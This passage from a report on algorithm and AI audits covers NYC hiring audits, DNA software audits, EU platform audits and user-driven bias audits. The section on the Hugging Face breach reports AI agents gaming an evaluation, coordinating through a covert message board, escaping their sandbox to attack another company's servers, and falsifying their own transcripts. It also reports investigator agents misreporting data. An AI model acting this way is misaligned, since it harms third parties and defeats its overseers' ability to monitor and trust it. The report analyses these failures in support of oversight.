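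DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But DCWP declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without one, an employer that wrongly considers itself exempt faces little risk of being caught.

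The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the former FTC official who rejected Facebook's privacy argument in the Ad Observatory dispute. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned the law firm's clients in November that DCWP now had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised them to inventory their automated hiring tools. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the City Council was meanwhile considering bills that would require outside validation of AI systems sold in the city.

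### DNA software that met the standard

A clear duty to test a system is not enough if the standard for the test is vague. American crime laboratories have to test probabilistic genotyping software before they use it in criminal cases. This software compares a DNA sample from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people, with a suspect's DNA. It produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the same results if the suspect did not

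A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample as they are if it isn't. An analyst first has to estimate how many people contributed to the mixture, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) compared ASB 018, a national standard for these tests, with the five audit reports they could find in a public repository. All five concerned STRmix, a program that 91 American laboratories use. When they interpreted each requirement as leniently as its wording allowed, all five reports could count as compliant. Only one laboratory had claimed compliance, and three of the audits were older than the standard, so the study is evidence of what the standard permits, not of how laboratories responded to it.

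The standard is meant to establish which kinds of samples the software can handle reliably. None of the five reports set such limits. Maryland's laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never stated what rate would be too high. In New York, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The New York report claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory hadn't tested this.

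Two other audits, including Maryland's, gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. A memo in Colorado's report suggests that the software's developer, not the laboratory, carried out at least part of the audit.

The standard's wording allows all this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of wrong estimates and perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard doesn't define how many samples are sufficient. Maryland used 17 five-person mixtures to test how well the software identified contributors and excluded others. Even if the software had been right about all 17, its true failure rate on such mixtures could have been about one in six.

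Courts can use a laboratory's limits to decide whether to admit evidence. Federal judges excluded STRmix-type evidence in two cases because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had established. In another case, the judge counted compliance with the relevant standards in favor of admitting the evidence. A laboratory that sets no limits can therefore still benefit from claiming compliance, while the defendant loses a ground for objecting. Audit washing, in which a weak audit makes a faulty system look sound, can happen this way without anyone lying.

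### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Many of the auditors are accounting and consulting firms, such as Ernst & Young, which audits Google. The auditor rates compliance with each legal obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For any rating other than "positive", the auditor must make recommendations, and the platform must publish a response that gives its reasons for rejecting any of them.

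The opinions were harsher than we might expect from auditors paid by the platforms. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that 19 services went through the first round in 2024, and all but Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

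These overall opinions exaggerate the failures, though, because one negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) reports that 79% of the separate conclusions were positive in the second round and 6% were negative, down from 11% in the first. If a platform had 30 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each one, it would fail at least one about 84% of the time. Readers need to check which obligations a platform failed, because a missing contact address could lead to the same overall opinion as a failure to protect children.

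Researchers have been more critical of how the auditors reached their conclusions. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) drew attention to compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. For example, if a platform has to explain its ad targeting to users and decides that a settings page is enough, an auditor who accepts this benchmark need only check that the page exists. To learn whether the page is accurate, the auditor would have to test it against the ads, as the AdFisher team did with Google's settings page.

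The other criticism is that platforms can replace their auditors. FTI Consulting, which audited X, was more critical than its peers, including on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) interprets this as a way to avoid acting on FTI's recommendations. Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, such as price. But as long as platforms choose their auditors, every auditor knows that it could lose the next year's contract over a critical report.

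It is too early to say whether the audits make platforms safer. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined how auditors handled profiling of minors, recommender systems and targeted ads, note that little is known about how effective the audits are.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years and published their results in 2013.

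They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

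Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters cut it most. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

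New York could copy much of this by collecting fees from employers, assigning auditors at random and recalculating a sample of impact ratios from the original data. Any scheme for auditing the most capable AI models will also face the question of who pays. But three differences make the Gujarat results an uncertain guide to AI.

Pollution has an agreed unit, and a second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney. Auditors can also check an impact ratio, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a platform has done enough to protect elections. Truthful reports also reduced pollution where the law set a limit and a regulator could punish factories for exceeding it. Local Law 144 sets no limit, so an employer could publish an accurate ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. Finally, the researchers knew which factories had to be audited. Random assignment would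 not help with an employer that says the law doesn't cover it.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. They found that audit systems differ widely in who selects the auditor, what the auditor may see and what must happen afterwards. They concluded that requiring audits without working out these details is unlikely to hold AI developers accountable. They also proposed, among other measures, a board to oversee auditors and a national incident reporting system to help regulators decide what to audit.

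American finance has a precedent for such a board. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but after the Enron accounting scandal Congress created a separate body to inspect the auditors' work. The auditors still have a conflict of interest, but inspection makes it riskier for them to act on it. An inspection board is probably easier to introduce than a common fund, though Gujarat's results are a reason to try the fund as well.

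### The case for imperfect audits

Defenders of mandatory audits can point out that the audits produced the documents that exposed most of these failures. Gerchick and colleagues built their dataset from reports that employers would otherwise have had little reason to publish, and the Comptroller found the 17 potential violations in audits companies had posted. The New York law also gave auditing firms paid work and practice. In Europe, FTI's critical findings gave the Commission evidence from an auditor with a legal right to examine X's data and premises. The judges who excluded DNA evidence relied on limits laboratories had set in their own tests.

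This is a good argument for audits that outsiders can check, but a much weaker one for audits they can't. A rejected applicant who sees that an employer's software "passed" may give up a valid complaint. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that regulators collect every audit in one public place, keep the old versions and require a standard format. New York could also make employers that consider themselves exempt declare what software they use and how they weigh its output. This would be a small burden for employers and would help the city distinguish those with nothing to report from those hiding something.

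## Outside evaluators of the most capable AI models

Employers in New York must at least hire an auditor, though they can choose a lenient one. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, mostly decide which outsiders to give access, what to show them and how much they can publish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers to investigate, on terms that both sides made public.

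### Who tests frontier models, and for what

Some evaluators, such as UK AISI, work for governments. Others are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies what AI agents can do by themselves and whether they behave as their developers intended. Developers also hire commercial firms. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings about the breach, and Anthropic announced a partnership on evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026.

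A capability test measures whether a model could do something dangerous, such as exploit a flaw in someone's software. The developer often switches off the model's safeguards first, because evaluators could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. A propensity test measures whether the model would do something harmful without being asked. For example, UK AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Evaluators can also test the safeguards, for instance by trying to get a dangerous request past a filter.

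After release, anyone with an account can test the public product with its safeguards on. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test anything else, including models that a company uses only internally. One of these models was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent tries to break into software through a particular weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment without open access to the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness couldn't be exploited.

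Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a store from which they were allowed to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13.

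Agents also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

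Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory and shut it down. It fixed some weaknesses and resumed the cyber tests on July 7.

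### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, and they spent six days there in total.

**Scope.** The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
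2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another. That excluded the June 27 decision to let the run continue, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of it.

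METR had just called for a much broader investigation. According to The Decoder, outsiders would also try to trace the misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

**Access.** The investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step reasoning. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

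Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators also couldn't query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the situation with small changes to see what would have stopped the model.

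Without the extra visits, the investigation would have ended after two days as planned, and the investigators might have published a mistake. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that only used the message board could easily have been missing. For the third, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board at all. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

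**Publication.** METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. OpenAI cited intellectual property in limiting verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. To protect readers, METR put a statement at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. If the two sides had disagreed over an important passage and couldn't agree on how to describe the omission, METR would have had to disclose that in the statement.

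METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that its investigators knew a report that embarrassed OpenAI might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the admission is a strong argument against relying on invitations. American air-crash investigators, by contrast, don't need the airline's permission to start work or to publish.

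### What the investigation added

Even on these terms, METR's report changed the understanding of why the agents attacked. OpenAI's explanation was that the agents thought Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But they wrongly assumed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed their motive.

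The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But the transcripts were the investigation's main evidence, and METR could not rule out more successful tampering.

### What evaluators say about their own methods

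Three people could not have read all the evidence in six days. There were about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to several million tokens, the words or fragments of words in which AI companies measure text. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that one of these agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators' agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the agent summarizing the episode did not make clear that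 this was deceptive.

METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Having another company's model read the transcripts would have made collusion less likely, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential material to a competitor. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own servers would have avoided that problem, though a weaker model might have made more mistakes.

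The investigators' claim that they had the right transcripts is easier to trust than a claim about why hundreds of agents did something, because it is simpler to check. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The problem extends beyond this investigation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. It is also hard to predict how people will use a model, and experts don't agree on which risks matter most. All of this is harder when a model detects signs that it is being tested. Two competent teams could therefore test the same frontier model and reach different conclusions about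 whether it is safe.

### The call for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside organizations to work inside such companies as embedded evaluators. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini of *Gender Shades*. They welcomed the idea but set five conditions for taking the results seriously. The Hugging Face investigation, which METR had published three weeks earlier, only partly met these conditions.

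| Condition | What the signatories want | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings | METR took no fee, but OpenAI could redact the report |
| Several evaluators | Different organizations for different risks, free to report disagreements | One joint team |
| Transparency | Public methods, findings and terms, with time-limited redactions on narrow grounds, and direct contact with the board | METR published its methods, findings and terms, but OpenAI could redact on any grounds |
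| Protection from retaliation | Protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | METR worried about losing future invitations |
| Access | The same systems, data and staff as senior employees who do comparable work | Interviews and data on request, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

Many of the signatories run or work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from more of this work. But their conditions would also constrain them. For example, a firm that earns much of its income by helping clients adopt a developer's models could not evaluate that developer.

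The condition on transparency will probably cause the most trouble. The signatories would let a company redact findings to protect intellectual property, the reason OpenAI gave for limiting quotations. Almost anything about an unreleased model could count as intellectual property, and the letter names nobody to settle disputes. An October Reuters story cited by Goyal and colleagues described a fight over what evaluators could make public.

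### Depth of access or range of testers

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that some important evidence exists only inside the company. No outsider could have queried the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. In the access experiments described earlier, seeing inside a model also helped auditors catch manipulated answers and lies. An embedded evaluator might also have learned of the June 27 alert in time to stop the run.

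Only a few organizations have the skills for this work, and a company will accept only some of them. These organizations depend on the company for access and work beside its staff, and some of their employees may hope to work there. If they all overlook the same risk, nobody else is in a position to notice it. Goyal and colleagues describe the alternative as a large body of outside auditors with more independence but less access.

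Many weak testers can do better than one strong tester. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, and each of 20 outside testers has a 10% chance. If the outsiders work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The advantage shrinks if the outsiders try the same things, and it disappears if the flaw is in a model they can't use.

Outsiders can also notice harm that insiders miss. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The letter's signatories treat embedding evaluators as a complement to broader outside access. That seems right, because a company with one friendly evaluator in its offices may feel less pressure to let anyone else test its models.

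### What the rules require

No general rule in California or the European Union requires developers to accept the kind of access the signatories want. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. They must also report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues explain are limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach began during an evaluation and injured nobody, so OpenAI had no duty to report it under this law.

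The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and to report serious incidents. The Act lets developers do the testing themselves, but it also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model and to appoint independent experts to do so. These powers are closer to those of an air-crash investigator than anything in California's law.

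The main federal commitment in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had called for embedded evaluators.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight in the two-page document:

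- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes problems

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

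It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire its external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

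The accord's auditors would examine a company's controls, which is a narrower job than examining its models. On June 27, OpenAI's tool raised an alert and staff investigated it, so an auditor with a checklist could have marked that control as effective. The failure was in the staff's judgment after that, and an auditor could find it only by reading the case and disagreeing with them.

The accord's commitments are voluntary for now, but Congress could make them mandatory. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require audits of frontier developers.

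### Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Under the accord, each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. This is the quickest arrangement to set up because it needs no new institution. But in other kinds of audit, a hired auditor would count as a second party, even if it is called independent in the accord. The company can replace a critical auditor the following year, as X did after its first audit under the Digital Services Act.

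Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers if accreditation became the norm, but the criticism of the accord is still fair. However, accreditation only removes unqualified auditors, and a developer could still pick the most lenient of those that remain.

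The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to companies, which would no longer choose their own. This resembles the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them.

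Gujarat had hundreds of factories, but only six companies signed the accord. If the six paid equal fees, each would supply a sixth of the budget. Because the proposed fees are opt-in, a company unhappy with its auditor could threaten to leave. There may also be too few qualified evaluators for neutral assignment to make much difference, especially after excluding those with conflicts of interest.

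Governments could instead test models themselves, as UK AISI does. Its staff don't depend on a developer's fees, and government testers can use classified weapons knowledge that private firms lack. But they answer to politicians, whose priorities change. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump canceled a May signing event for an order on reviewing frontier models because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He later signed a version without ceremony, and companies' participation was described as voluntary.

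Garcia and Siegel Singh also worry about political pressure. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence, so they prefer private auditors under federal oversight to testing by an agency. But the same pressure could still reach a federal clearinghouse, which would decide who is accredited and who audits whom.

The opt-in fee is probably the easiest weakness to fix. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out, like the New York employers that decided the hiring law didn't apply to them. Congress could make participation a condition of selling AI models to the federal government, which would give the largest developers a reason to join and make leaving expensive.

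## How users find harms that experts miss

Evaluators have to decide what to test, no matter who chooses and pays them. Before Twitter began cropping photographs automatically in 2018, its staff checked whether the software favored faces of a particular race or gender. Outsiders later found biases involving white hair, Arabic writing and the skin color of emojis, none of which the staff had checked for.

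### Why planned tests miss some harms

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues studied people who notice harmful behavior in a system during ordinary use and then investigate it. They argue that these users can find problems that planned audits miss. Some harms appear only when people use a product in ways its designers didn't foresee, and testers may lack the experience to recognize other harms. One product team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image captioning software, but learned only after launch that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as churches.

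Tests of language models have the same weakness. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers from a fixed dataset, which can hide failures that appear only in deployment. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports how 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work described their jobs. They often did not see subtle risks to vulnerable users until after release.

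Users also see rarer failures than auditors do because there are far more users. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, an auditor who tries 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a product used a million times a day, it will occur about ten times a day. But a user still has to recognize the failure and tell somebody.

### From one complaint to a public investigation

Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases of users investigating algorithmic harms and divided the process into four stages: noticing a problem, telling others, forming and testing explanations, and pressing for a remedy. Many investigations skip a stage or stop early.

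A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate translated the Persian for "condolences" as "congratulations" in English when the phrase was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for more nationalities.

How much testing a complaint needs depends on what it alleges. When Google Photos labeled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", one example was enough to show the harm, because the app should never do that to anyone. A claim that a system treats one group worse than another needs a comparison across many cases, as in Sweeney's study of arrest ads.

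Good evidence doesn't guarantee attention, though, and users can get attention without it. Small business owners suspected that Yelp, a review site, hid their positive reviews after they refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forums and attracted wide publicity. The Federal Trade Commission received nearly 700 complaints (Shen and colleagues call them lawsuits, but the article they cite describes complaints). The owners' lawsuits failed, and nobody proved the bias.

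On Booking.com, by contrast, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site still displayed a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, and a researcher later confirmed the bias in a formal audit, but the guests had no forum and could only warn one another in their hotel reviews. The case got little publicity, though Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

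Shen and colleagues began with well-known cases and searched the news for more, so their collection can't show how often users' complaints have no result. As the paper describes them, nine of the 15 cases began with researchers, programmers or other people in technology, who are less ordinary users than the term "everyday" suggests. Joy Buolamwini, for example, started the work behind *Gender Shades* after face-analysis software failed to detect her face. The cases support the value of personal experience more than the idea that expertise is unnecessary.

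### Twitter users test the photo cropper

The best-documented case began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a researcher, posted on Twitter that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face. The picture in his post showed both of them, but Twitter's preview cropped it to show only Madland, who is white. Madland swapped the two sides of the picture, and the preview still left out the colleague.

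Another user put Mitch McConnell, a white US senator, at one end of a long image and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that his red tie might be the reason, so the user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. People then varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

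Changing one feature and keeping the rest the same is sound experimental practice, and the paired tests of landlords take a similar approach. But people share the most striking examples, so viral posts can't show how often the software picks a white face over a Black one. One user ran a more systematic test with 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, and the software picked the Black face more often.

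Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) described how the company tested its cropping software before launch. Staff put two faces into one image and recorded which one the software selected, repeating this 200 times for each pair of demographic groups. They found no racial or gender bias. The company promised to test again and to give users more control over cropping.

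### What Twitter's own study found

Twitter's researchers published their new study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the following May. For each comparison, they drew one celebrity photograph at random from each of two groups, joined the two side by side and ran the cropping model. They repeated this 10,000 times. The model gave every part of the image a saliency score, which predicted how likely people were to look there, and Twitter centered the crop on the highest-scoring point.

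| Comparison | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

If the model had no preference, every figure would be 50%. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported the first result as an "8% difference from demographic parity". This is easy to misread, because the model chose women 58% of the time and men 42%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The public argument had been mostly about race, but the difference by gender was twice as large.

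The margin of error was about one percentage point, but it covers only random variation in which photographs were paired. The smallest group had 213 photographs, which the researchers reused many times, so the results are less certain for people in general.

The earlier test may have missed the racial bias because it was too small. If the model chose white faces 54% of the time, a test with 200 pairs would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five. For the 58% preference for women, the chance would be about three in five. The photographs in the two tests differed, so this is only a possible explanation, but it doesn't depend on anyone using the software in an unexpected way.

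Yee and colleagues also looked for a cause. When they scored each photograph separately, before joining any together, the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men the model now favored Black faces. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. That contrast would also explain the user's opposite result on a white background, though Yee and colleagues call their explanations speculative.

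Small differences in score also had large effects. If one face scored 0.90 and another 0.89, the crop centered on the first face every time, so everyone who posted the picture got the same preview. Popular posts spread that preview further.

Users also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies. In January 2019, some noticed that the preview of a news site's picture of four AI researchers cut off the heads of both women but neither man. Few people joined that discussion. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of each gender and found at most three per group in which the crop missed the head, usually because of a jersey number or a badge. That makes a strong general tendency unlikely, but the sample was small and contained celebrity photographs rather than the news pictures that had prompted the complaint.

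The study recommended dropping automatic cropping instead of adjusting it, because even a model that chose every group equally often would stop people from deciding how to present themselves. In May 2021 Twitter began showing photos with standard aspect ratios in full on phones. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) says Twitter removed the algorithm entirely that month, but Twitter wrote after August that it was still working to remove it.

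### The first bias bounty

Twitter then ran a bias bounty, inviting the public to look for harms its own study had not covered. A bias bounty works like a bug bounty, but pays outsiders for showing that a system treats groups unequally. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), the contest ran from July 30 to August 6, and entrants received the model and the cropping code.

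Entrants had to describe the harm and submit code that reproduced it. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how four judges scored the entries. Each entry earned points for its type of harm, and stereotyping or underrepresentation earned more than economic harm. Harms from natural images earned more than those that required a doctored image. The judges then multiplied the points according to how severe the harm was, how many people it affected and how likely it was. They also rewarded clear evidence and creativity.

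Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* described the five winning entries.

| Prize | Finding |
|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | Making a face slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned or more feminine raised its score |
| Second, $1,000 | The model rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures |
| Third, $500 | The model favored English over Arabic script in memes |
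| Most innovative, $1,000 | The model preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalizable, $1,000 | Adding padding around an image could prevent cropping |

Another outside test, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, examined social class. The model favored expensive objects over cheap ones, but cheap rooms over expensive ones.

In one week, the bounty extended the inquiry from race and gender to age, disability and language. *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, by Kayser-Bril of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, quotes a member of Twitter's ethics team as saying that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". Kayser-Bril calculated that the $7,000 in prizes equaled about two weeks of a software engineer's wages. There were more than 30 entries, so about 25 entrants received nothing. The users who had exposed the problem in 2020 weren't paid either.

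The scoring rules also gave entrants less reason to investigate harms to small groups, such as transgender people, because harms that affected more people scored higher. Twitter never published the winners' scores, so outsiders could not tell how much this mattered. The company also took little risk, since users had already exposed the cropper's flaws and Twitter had begun to withdraw it. A bounty on the algorithm that orders posts or targets ads would have been a stronger test of the company's openness.

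In a late 2024 search limited to English, Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programs, and Twitter was the only company to have run one on its own product. The US Defense Department offered $24,000 for finding biases in an openly available language model. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won by showing that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men.

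Other programs moved away from asking people what had gone wrong for them. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's ethics team, ran contests that included one to build a model for detecting extremist images. Such contests may produce useful software, but they mostly attract people who can already program. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners across the programs mainly had quantitative backgrounds.

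### Helping users to investigate

Researchers have tried to give people without technical training a larger role in audits. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), Alicia DeVos and colleagues watched people look for harmful algorithmic behavior while thinking aloud, asked them to keep diaries, and brought them together in workshops. Their experience of social bias strongly influenced where they searched and how they interpreted the results. Discussion helped because one person could notice a harm another had missed. This is a good reason to recruit testers with varied backgrounds, since people who have had similar lives will share some blind spots.

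*End-User Audits* (2022), by Michelle Lam, Danaë Metaxa and colleagues, describes a way to reduce the work involved. Someone who thinks a website's filter for toxic comments misjudges insults against their community might have to label thousands of comments to show a pattern. Lam's team built a tool called IndieLabel that needs only a small number of labels from each user. It compares them with labels from many earlier raters to predict how the user would judge the remaining comments. It then shows the topics on which those predictions differ most from the filter's scores, and the user reads the examples and writes a report.

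Seventeen people without technical backgrounds used the tool to audit a widely used toxicity filter. They rediscovered problems that formal audits had reported and found others that had received little attention. The filter missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups now use for themselves. A word list can't distinguish this use of a slur from an attack, because the word is the same in both.

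However, the predictions probably work best for users who resemble many of the earlier raters, and worst for people from small groups, whose views an ordinary audit is also most likely to miss. Users therefore need to check the flagged comments themselves before relying on the overall pattern.

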